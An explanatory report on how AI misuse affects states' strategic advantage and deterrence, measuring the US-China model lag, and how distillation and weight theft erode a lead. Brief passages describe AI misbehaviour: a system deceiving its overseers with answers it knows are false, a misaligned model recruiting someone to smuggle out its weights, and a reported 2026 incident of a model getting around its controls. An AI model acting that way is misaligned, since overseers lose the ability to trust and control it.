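# How misuse of AI affects states' strategic advantage, deterrence and the risks of competition

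## What strategic advantage is and how misuse of AI can reduce it

Strategic advantage is a lasting edge that lets a state deter, coerce or outperform its rivals. Governments expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give them such an edge by improving weapons and intelligence, speeding up science and making their economies more productive. The United States and China build most of the leading systems, and many other states depend on one or the other for access. Misuse of AI means deliberately using a system to cause harm or in breach of its terms of access. It can shrink a leader's edge. For example, a rival may steal a model, a small armed group may use one to plan an attack, or an intelligence service may use one to work out what another state is hiding.

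### Having a technology and using it

The British government made strategic advantage a central idea of its 2021 review of security and foreign policy without an agreed definition of the term. The Ministry of Defence then asked the research organisation RAND Europe to test its working definition, an actor's relative ability to achieve its objectives in a given situation. Black, Dascalu and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic advantage in a competitive age*, drew on twelve historical cases and proposed a fuller definition. They say an actor has strategic advantage when it is more likely than others, friendly or hostile, to get what it wants in a contest, crisis or conflict, and has already shaped the terms of competition to favour its own strengths.

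Neither version requires the edge to last. Requiring that is demanding, because Black and colleagues found that many individual advantages are fleeting, as rivals counter them or move the contest elsewhere. A model that beats every competitor for three months gives its owner a lead, which becomes a strategic advantage only if the owner uses it to gain something longer-lasting. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary first-mover gains in economics from gains that reinforce themselves. Decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats the capabilities this would require as speculative, but adds that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about them anyway.

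Black and colleagues also distinguish a state's potential (its resources, economy, population and geography) from its propensity, meaning how efficiently it turns that potential into results. France had the stronger army in Algeria between 1954 and 1962 but lost the country to a movement with more political legitimacy. A state can likewise have access to AI but fail to turn it into results. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) quote the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, who compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw "wired shut".

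A thief acquires AI technology but not the skill, staff and institutions that make it useful, which matters when judging the effects of theft. The ability to use AI also matters to states that will never build a leading model. Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), however, warns that states without AI of their own risk falling behind and must accept the risks of a foreign supply chain.

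### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Harm from AI can come about in several ways, and the differences affect who should answer for it and what would prevent it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort cases by who, if anyone, means harm:

- **Misuse**: a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use a model to attack a power grid.
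- **Misalignment**: the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for instance by giving its overseers convincing answers that it has the information to recognise as false.
- **Mistake, or accident**: neither user nor system foresees the harm. An AI agent running a grid might burn out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risk**: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

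Shah and colleagues say that these categories of risk overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, divides the risks differently. It groups unreliable output and loss of human control together as "malfunctions", separate from malicious use.

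Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show why the distinctions are hard for outsiders to apply. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an OpenAI model got around its controls and affected real infrastructure, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because the company had misconfigured its tests. Neither case was misuse, because no user was trying to harm the organisations affected. But the owner of a breached server sees an intrusion either way, and a foreign government may have to decide how to respond before it knows whether anyone intended it.

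Making models obedient leaves misuse possible and may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning a system with its users' goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. By the same reasoning, an obedient model is more useful to anyone who steals it.

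How much a misuser gains depends on more than the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the assisted user's capability schematically as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the model can do, and $X$ is the relevant outside access that the assisted user has. The formula gives no way to calculate a number, but it does explain why the same model may help a trained chemist a great deal and a novice hardly at all, or the reverse. The quantity an assessor needs is uplift: how much AI adds to what the actor could do with other available tools. A comparison with an unaided person will overstate it, because the real alternative usually includes a search engine, textbooks and colleagues.

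### Whose misuse?

States and companies disagree about what counts as misuse, partly because most definitions leave the decision to the developer. Shah and colleagues' definition refers to the developer's intent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents that borrows terms from the European Union's AI Act, counts any use that departs from the provider's intended purpose as misuse, even when the system worked as designed. Under either definition, a private firm can rule out uses that a government considers normal military business. That happened in early 2026, when contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Segal recounts that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model Claude to support operations in Iran.

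Rival states disagree more deeply about what counts as misuse. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, 87% of whom serve or have served in the US government. About 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from advanced AI, and respondents worried in particular about losing American technological superiority. Yet a Chinese military unit that uses a Chinese model to look for weaknesses in American networks does not breach anyone's terms of access, and Beijing would call it defence or intelligence work. Tehran could equally call the American use of Claude "misuse". The World Internet Conference, whose contributors are mostly Chinese companies and institutes, avoids the problem by leaving military AI out of its study. Its misuse category covers fraud, cyber attacks and access to dangerous knowledge,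 which governments can more easily agree on.

An assessor has to say which test a case meets (harm or breach of terms) and who is applying it, but does not have to settle who is in the right. A state can also lose advantage without any misuse, as when a rival catches up through its own research or by lawfully downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone. Counting such losses as damage from misuse would inflate the estimate and suggest the wrong remedy.

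### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence discourages an attack by shaping what the attacker expects. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when a state builds missile defences and buries its command posts. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as nuclear-armed states do, and depends on the victim's ability to identify the attacker. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics make it very hard to hide the source of a nuclear attack. A sophisticated cyber attack, or a biological weapon whose effects take a long time to appear, might leave no such evidence.

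A nuclear state must also be able to retaliate after a first strike, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. The United States, Britain, France and Russia rely for this on submarines that carry ballistic missiles, on the assumption that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. AI-driven progress in undersea sensing could one day weaken that assumption.

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend. On the Western Front in the First World War, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches meant that attackers needed far more resources than defenders. But technology alone does not determine the balance. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite critics who doubt that anyone can specify it separately from doctrine and skill. They also cite Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that it shifts with how much both sides invest.

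A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In a standard example, a state builds missile defences to protect its cities, and its rival builds more missiles because it fears that its own retaliation would no longer get through. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence and when observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Much AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Software that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in a rival's networks.

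The dilemma can produce a crisis without any misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every danger into misuse or accident, because the destabilising effects of AI on nuclear deterrence or cyber conflict fit neither category.

### Three pathways from AI to national power

Pruet and colleagues offer a framework for organising the effects of AI on relations between states. They work for OpenAI, which has a stake in the subject. Their paper suggests that computing may become a decisive national resource and that governments need better information from AI laboratories. OpenAI has pledged $500 billion over four years for computing infrastructure through its Stargate project, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. All eighteen people the paper thanks for interviews work or have worked for American institutions, and one is OpenAI's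 chief economist. The framework is useful as a list of possible effects to examine, but it is weak evidence of what will happen. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge this, reporting that nobody they interviewed was confident of predicting the future.

**Force and deterrence.** This pathway covers changes in what states and smaller groups can do to one another. Pruet and colleagues give most weight to the pace of military science. Governments plan submarines and missiles decades ahead, assuming that science will advance at roughly its historical rate. If it sped up sharply, they would be left with equipment designed for conditions that no longer exist.

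**Resources for national power.** New technology can change which resources a state needs. Germany's Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia reduced its dependence on imported saltpetre for explosives and disturbed existing alliances and power structures. AI may make states dependent on compute, meaning the chips and electricity used to train and run models. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a state with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity would make discoveries decisively faster. They propose measuring how much model output a country can sustain and how long it would take to redirect that capacity in an emergency.

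How AI capability grows affects the danger of war. If it grows gradually with resources, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by fighting than by waiting. If it jumps at some threshold and gives the first state to cross it a decisive lead, a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later starts to look rational. In a middle case, AI is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cyber security, and ordinary elsewhere.

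**Understanding of the competitive environment.** States act on what they know of one another, and AI may change how long they can keep secrets. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics. A model might infer social secrets from patterns of behaviour and rediscover technological ones from scratch. Outside researchers did the latter without AI when they rediscovered and published public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had discovered years earlier and kept secret.

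### How misuse drains an advantage

**The rival gains the capability.** It may steal the weights of the leader's model, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is called distillation. This first reduces the leader's advantage in resources, because the rival avoids part of the cost that was supposed to keep it behind. It later reduces the leader's advantage in military force if the rival can put the model to use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies a gap in deterrence, because private companies hold most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and the US government has not clearly committed to protecting them or punishing attackers.

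**Weaker actors gain means of harm.** Generous and colleagues use the search for new code-breaking methods to illustrate how AI could lower costs. Six experts at $20,000 a month each might produce one promising idea in a year, at a cost of over a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. On those figures, the AI search would be cheaper even if each candidate were a million times less likely to work than the experts' idea. The figures are rough guesses, and the calculation holds only where answers are easy to check, as in code-breaking but not in most of biology. But low prices help small groups as well as national laboratories, and threats of punishment are less likely to deter a group with no territory to strike. Generous and colleagues saw no sign in November 2025 that AI let small groups seriously threaten a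 nation's survival. They added that this might reflect only the technology of the time, and models have improved a good deal since.

Open-weight models make this route harder to close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall these models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that people may use them without any monitoring.

**States can lose secrets and warning time.** In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from openly available data. The survey measured informed opinion and did not test any model. States may also get less warning of a rival's weapons research. A conventional weapons programme needs laboratories, test sites and many specialists, all of which a foreign intelligence service can hope to notice. Research that AI agents carry out inside a data centre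 may be almost invisible from outside, so a state could learn of a rival's breakthrough only when the rival uses it.

### The questions in order

The order of the assessment matters because each answer affects how significant the next one is. For example, a theft that saves a follower three months does little harm to a leader who is five years ahead, but it eliminates a three-month lead.

1. How far ahead is the leader, in which capabilities, and how long would a follower need to match it?
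2. How much do copying and theft shorten that time, beyond what the follower would gain from its own research and from models that anyone may download?
3. How much uplift does AI give to attackers, from state hackers to small groups interested in biological weapons or mass persuasion, and how much does it give to defenders?
4. After those losses, can the state still deter an attack? Would its retaliatory forces survive, and could it identify the attacker?
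5. Does the lead itself give a rival reason to threaten or sabotage the leader's AI programme?
6. Which national plans assume the lead, and what becomes of them if it proves shorter than expected?
7. Does faster competition raise or lower the total risk, including for states outside the race, and could the rivals agree limits that each is able to check?

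## Measuring how far ahead a state is

The usual measure of a lead in AI is capability lag, the time a follower takes to match what the leader could already do. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Some commentators estimated a few weeks or nearly a year, occasionally for the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how people measured the lag.

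### Turning test scores into months

Testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark works badly over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

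$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability needed to score 50%) and $a_b$ describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all these values together so that they reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. A model can therefore get an ECI score without taking every test.

A follower's lag is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its data end in December 2025. In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months,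 according to CAISI evaluation*.

A second comparison by Epoch AI, with data to May 2026, found that open-weight models had been four months, or 8 ECI points, behind closed ones since January. The difference between this figure and the earlier seven months does not show that China gained three months, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open-weight model that spring, was 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range of 155 to 166 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

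### One model, five lags

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and the next day's headline was Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. scaling01 calculated the lag in several ways and got very different answers:

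| Index and method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, fitted trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forecast time for China to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

The choice of index explains the difference between the first two rows and the next two. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its own index, and at the time it gave 58% to agent tasks and short coding problems, which favored K3. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

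The first four rows give a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, so its lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. The last row gives a forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present best, here Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. The two lags are equal only if the gap in time stays constant. Planners usually want the forward-looking figure because they want to know how long an advantage will last, but it is a forecast and much less certain. All the ECI rows also depend on a preliminary score for K3 from a handful of tests.

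The lag also varies by subject. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models at cyber attack tasks. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber security. A state worried about attacks on its power grid should use the cyber security estimate rather than results for web design, where K3 came first.

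### The autumn of 2026

A follower's lag grows between its releases and drops on the day of a new one, so an estimate made that week will understate its usual lag. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘宗明, 2026) reports that China's developers released only cheaper "Flash" models between late July and late October, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagship models. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 and took fourth place on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

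By early December the same model scored only 46 to 47, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The most likely reason is that the index had changed. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains that version 5 gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions, which developers cannot train for, and 55% to complex agent tasks. Huxiu counted no Chinese model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points, up from four in January. The new weights may account for some of that growth, but some is real, since in little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

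Epoch's index also shows American frontier models improving quickly. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), against roughly 156 for K3 in July. K3.1 Pro will have closed part of that gap.

Even a lag that stays at seven months can mean a growing difference in what the two sides' models can do, because the frontier now advances faster. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". The ECI gives a rough idea of the change. The frontier gained about 24 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or 0.8 a month. It gained about 14 points between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, or 2.8 a month. A six-month lag was about 5 points at the first rate and about 17 at the second. The second period is short, and Fable 5.2 was above trend, so the true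 change is probably smaller.

At the end of 2026, the US lead over China in released models seems to be about six to nine months. The writer Dan Wang gives that range in *America and China*, which the Hoover Institution published in Freedom Frequency in November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the upper end at nine months.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

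Public scores leave out systems that developers keep private. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model derived from it, came out only in June. On this account, K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were holding back their best systems.

China has unreleased models as well. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap might therefore be smaller or larger than it appears in public comparisons. An assessor without access to classified information should widen the estimate in both directions. A hidden model adds to a state's strategic advantage only if the state can use it, and a company's reasons for keeping a model from the public may also lead it to keep the model from its own government.

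### Chips, costs and national capacity

The American lead in compute is larger than the lead in models. Wang puts the compute lead at roughly seven to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which gives the same ratio. 何映辰 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese report on Epoch's data, that chip counts are misleading because China's chips, about 18% of the world's total, are weaker on average. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

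These figures are limited because Epoch works mainly from customs records, which show where a chip was sent but not who uses it. Wang notes that Chinese laboratories rent or smuggle some of the chips they need, so they probably have access to more compute than is located in China.

A lead in compute also does not convert neatly into a lead in months. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles about every nine months. If China's total grew at that pace, it would take about 25 months, or 2.8 doublings, to reach the present American total. Yet China's models are less than a year behind, because its engineers get more out of each chip and because followers can learn from leaders, including by distillation. Compute is a better guide to how much AI a country can run at once. Two states may have equally good models, but the one with seven times the compute can run far more copies to find software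 flaws or analyse satellite images.

The cost per task determines how far a budget goes, and the position has shifted here too. In July, K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, an American model it outranked on one popular test. In December, by Huxiu's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. List prices per word of output may not reflect this difference, since some models produce far more text to finish the same job. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens (fragments of words) on the Artificial Analysis tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million.

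Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI propose two measures of national capacity. **National Inference Compute** is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality, for example in tokens per day. **Compute Mobilization Latency** is how long it takes for computing capacity to become available after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. The second matters because most American compute belongs to private companies that use it for paying customers.

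Suppose that a leader can produce seven units of output a month but needs five months to redirect its data centres, while its rival can produce one unit a month and redirect everything immediately. After $T \geq 5$ months of crisis, the leader has produced $7(T-5)$ units and the rival $T$. The rival is ahead until nearly the end of the sixth month, so the leader's sevenfold advantage could be worth nothing in a short war.

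Both measures would be hard to apply. Tokens from a weak model are worth less than tokens from a strong one, so comparing output requires a judgment about what counts as equal quality. Processor speed is a poor substitute for measured output, because a new chip can improve output by much more than its raw speed suggests. Latency is even harder to estimate, because it depends on laws, contracts and security clearances that a government may never have tested in an emergency.

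### From a model to a military

The most common error is to read a benchmark gap as a military gap. Armed forces have to buy a system, secure it, connect it to their data and train people to use it. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" militarily, because this work takes years. A simple sum helps to test the claim:

$$\text{net military lead} = \text{capability lag} + \text{rival's adoption time} - \text{own adoption time}$$

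If a rival gets an equivalent model seven months after the leader, and needs 18 months to bring it into service while the leader needs 24, the leader fields its model 24 months after getting it and the rival follows at month 25. The leader's net lead is $7 + 18 - 24 = 1$ month.

The adoption times are invented, but the sum shows that the argument is only partly right. Slow adoption does not erase a lead by itself. If both sides needed 24 months, or 48, the leader would still be seven months ahead. The lead depends on the difference between the two sides' adoption times, and small changes in that difference have large effects. With the other numbers fixed, Epoch's historical range of four to 14 months of lag would put the leader anywhere from two months behind to eight months ahead. Cutting its own adoption time by six months would help the leader as much as extending its technical lead from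 seven months to 13.

There is little evidence on whether the United States or China adopts AI faster. The Cipher Brief points out that China's system lets the state draw civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation. It also cites a Stanford index that ranks the United States 24th in AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore. That ranking covers civilian use, however, so it is weak evidence about military adoption. American forces were already using Claude to support operations in Iran in early 2026. Adoption time also varies with the task, so it makes sense to calculate a state's lead separately for each capability. Analysts can use a model on an existing classified network fairly soon, but a missile or drone needs a model that works without a connection, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon doesn't meet that need because it provides access only through the cloud.

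The argument that adoption matters more than invention is weakest when the developer is also the user. AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% six months earlier. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow before any army has finished procurement.

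### More than one race

Measuring a state's lead as a lag also assumes that both sides have the same goal. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish at least five races between the United States and China, including integrating AI into national security organisations, integrating it into the economy and shaping the technology that the rest of the world uses. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, writes that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI with physical machines. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers want AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, writes that China aims for dominance through cheap, open-weight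 systems that other countries adopt.

On that view, comparing the best American and Chinese models leaves out much of what China is good at. It also leaves out how many strong labs each country has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure of any one of them would do China little harm. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that is choosing what to build on may care more about price and the freedom to run a model on its own machines than about an 18-point gap between the best models.

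The difference between American and Chinese goals may not be settled. Brookings attributes China's course to constraints on its industry as well as to policy. The main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls make worse. The US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026 concluded that Beijing aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. If it solved its chip problem, it would have the electricity to run far larger data centres, and its priorities might change.

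## Estimating what copying and theft take from the lead

Copying and theft shorten a leader's lead by the difference between its rival's actual lag and the longer lag the rival would have had without them. Analysts can observe only the actual lag, about six to nine months for China at the end of 2026. To estimate the longer lag, they have to guess how fast Chinese developers would have progressed using only their own research and models that anyone may download. American agencies think they would have progressed much more slowly, but several researchers who train models professionally doubt it.

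A rival can copy a model by distilling it or by stealing its weights. Distillation needs only the model's answers, which the rival can buy, through someone else's account if necessary. Stealing the weights requires breaking into the company that holds them or recruiting someone inside it.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible answers. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough information for that. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word now usually refers to the cruder method of collecting a stronger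 model's written answers and training a weaker model to predict them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Distillation helps more at some stages of training than at others. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates good worked solutions, and another model's answers are ideal for this, especially if they include step-by-step reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training reinforces whatever worked. Another model's answers are much less useful here, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a way round this in which the stronger model grades the weaker model's attempts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that this helps much, because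 such grading is unreliable and the best models are too expensive to use for it.

Beren (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues similarly in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data is an excellent starting point but that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed in its original paper on R1, its first well-known reasoning model, that it could train such a model without starting from reasoning examples taken from another model. The result worked, though it was less efficient and behaved a little oddly.

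Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets out what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
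| Student, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics but only 36% on the harder set. Someone who tested only the easier set would conclude that distillation had copied nearly all of the teacher's ability. The student's science result is also weaker than it looks, because GPQA questions have four choices and guessing scores 25% on average.

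Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a given level across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular tests and do worse elsewhere.

A distilled model can still outperform the model it learned from on some tasks. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, citing the cyber security skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because the company had distilled it well from versions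 of Opus.

### The American accusation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies evaded regional restrictions through a grey market of proxy services and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. They say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and made development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figures for the time or money saved.

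They also write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, and a government can be aware of a practice without ordering it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct. If Beijing does not direct the copying, a threat against the Chinese state may do little to change what six competing companies do.

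The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It lists American models that it says DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. But the list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. None of these can have contributed to the original V3 or R1.

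The agencies may mean later versions. The May 2025 update to R1, which Mowshowitz discussed at the time in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, is still too early. V3.2, finalized in December 2025, is late enough to have drawn on all three American models, but the stated period would still be wrong because it ended before any of the three was public. The most likely explanation is loose drafting, and the agencies' underlying evidence could still be true. But an assessor can't use the list to estimate how much American models contributed to R1, the release that first persuaded many people that China was catching up.

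The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with the release dates. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 less than seven weeks later, on 16 July. Restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that distillation from Claude, probably from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it.

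*Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) reports that K3 introduced itself as Claude 15% of the time. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text, how much there was or whether it made K3 any better. Fable 5 is unlikely to account for much of K3's ability, although the agencies may have records that outsiders lack, and a developer can add new data late in training.

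Moonshot's list of source models also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs would not in itself breach anyone's terms of access, so it does not count as a loss from misuse.

### Where the figure of 44.8 million comes from

The most widely used numbers come from one company, Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated 10 June in which the company attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made over about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In October the Special Competitive Studies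 Project, an American policy group, added the two disclosures together in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts.

SCSP acknowledges weaknesses in this total. The figures are the provider's allegations, and nobody has independently verified them. They cover different periods, and each is a minimum. The four companies' minimums add up to 45.35 million, slightly more than the headline number. The total also leaves out whatever Anthropic failed to detect and everything Chinese companies extracted from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

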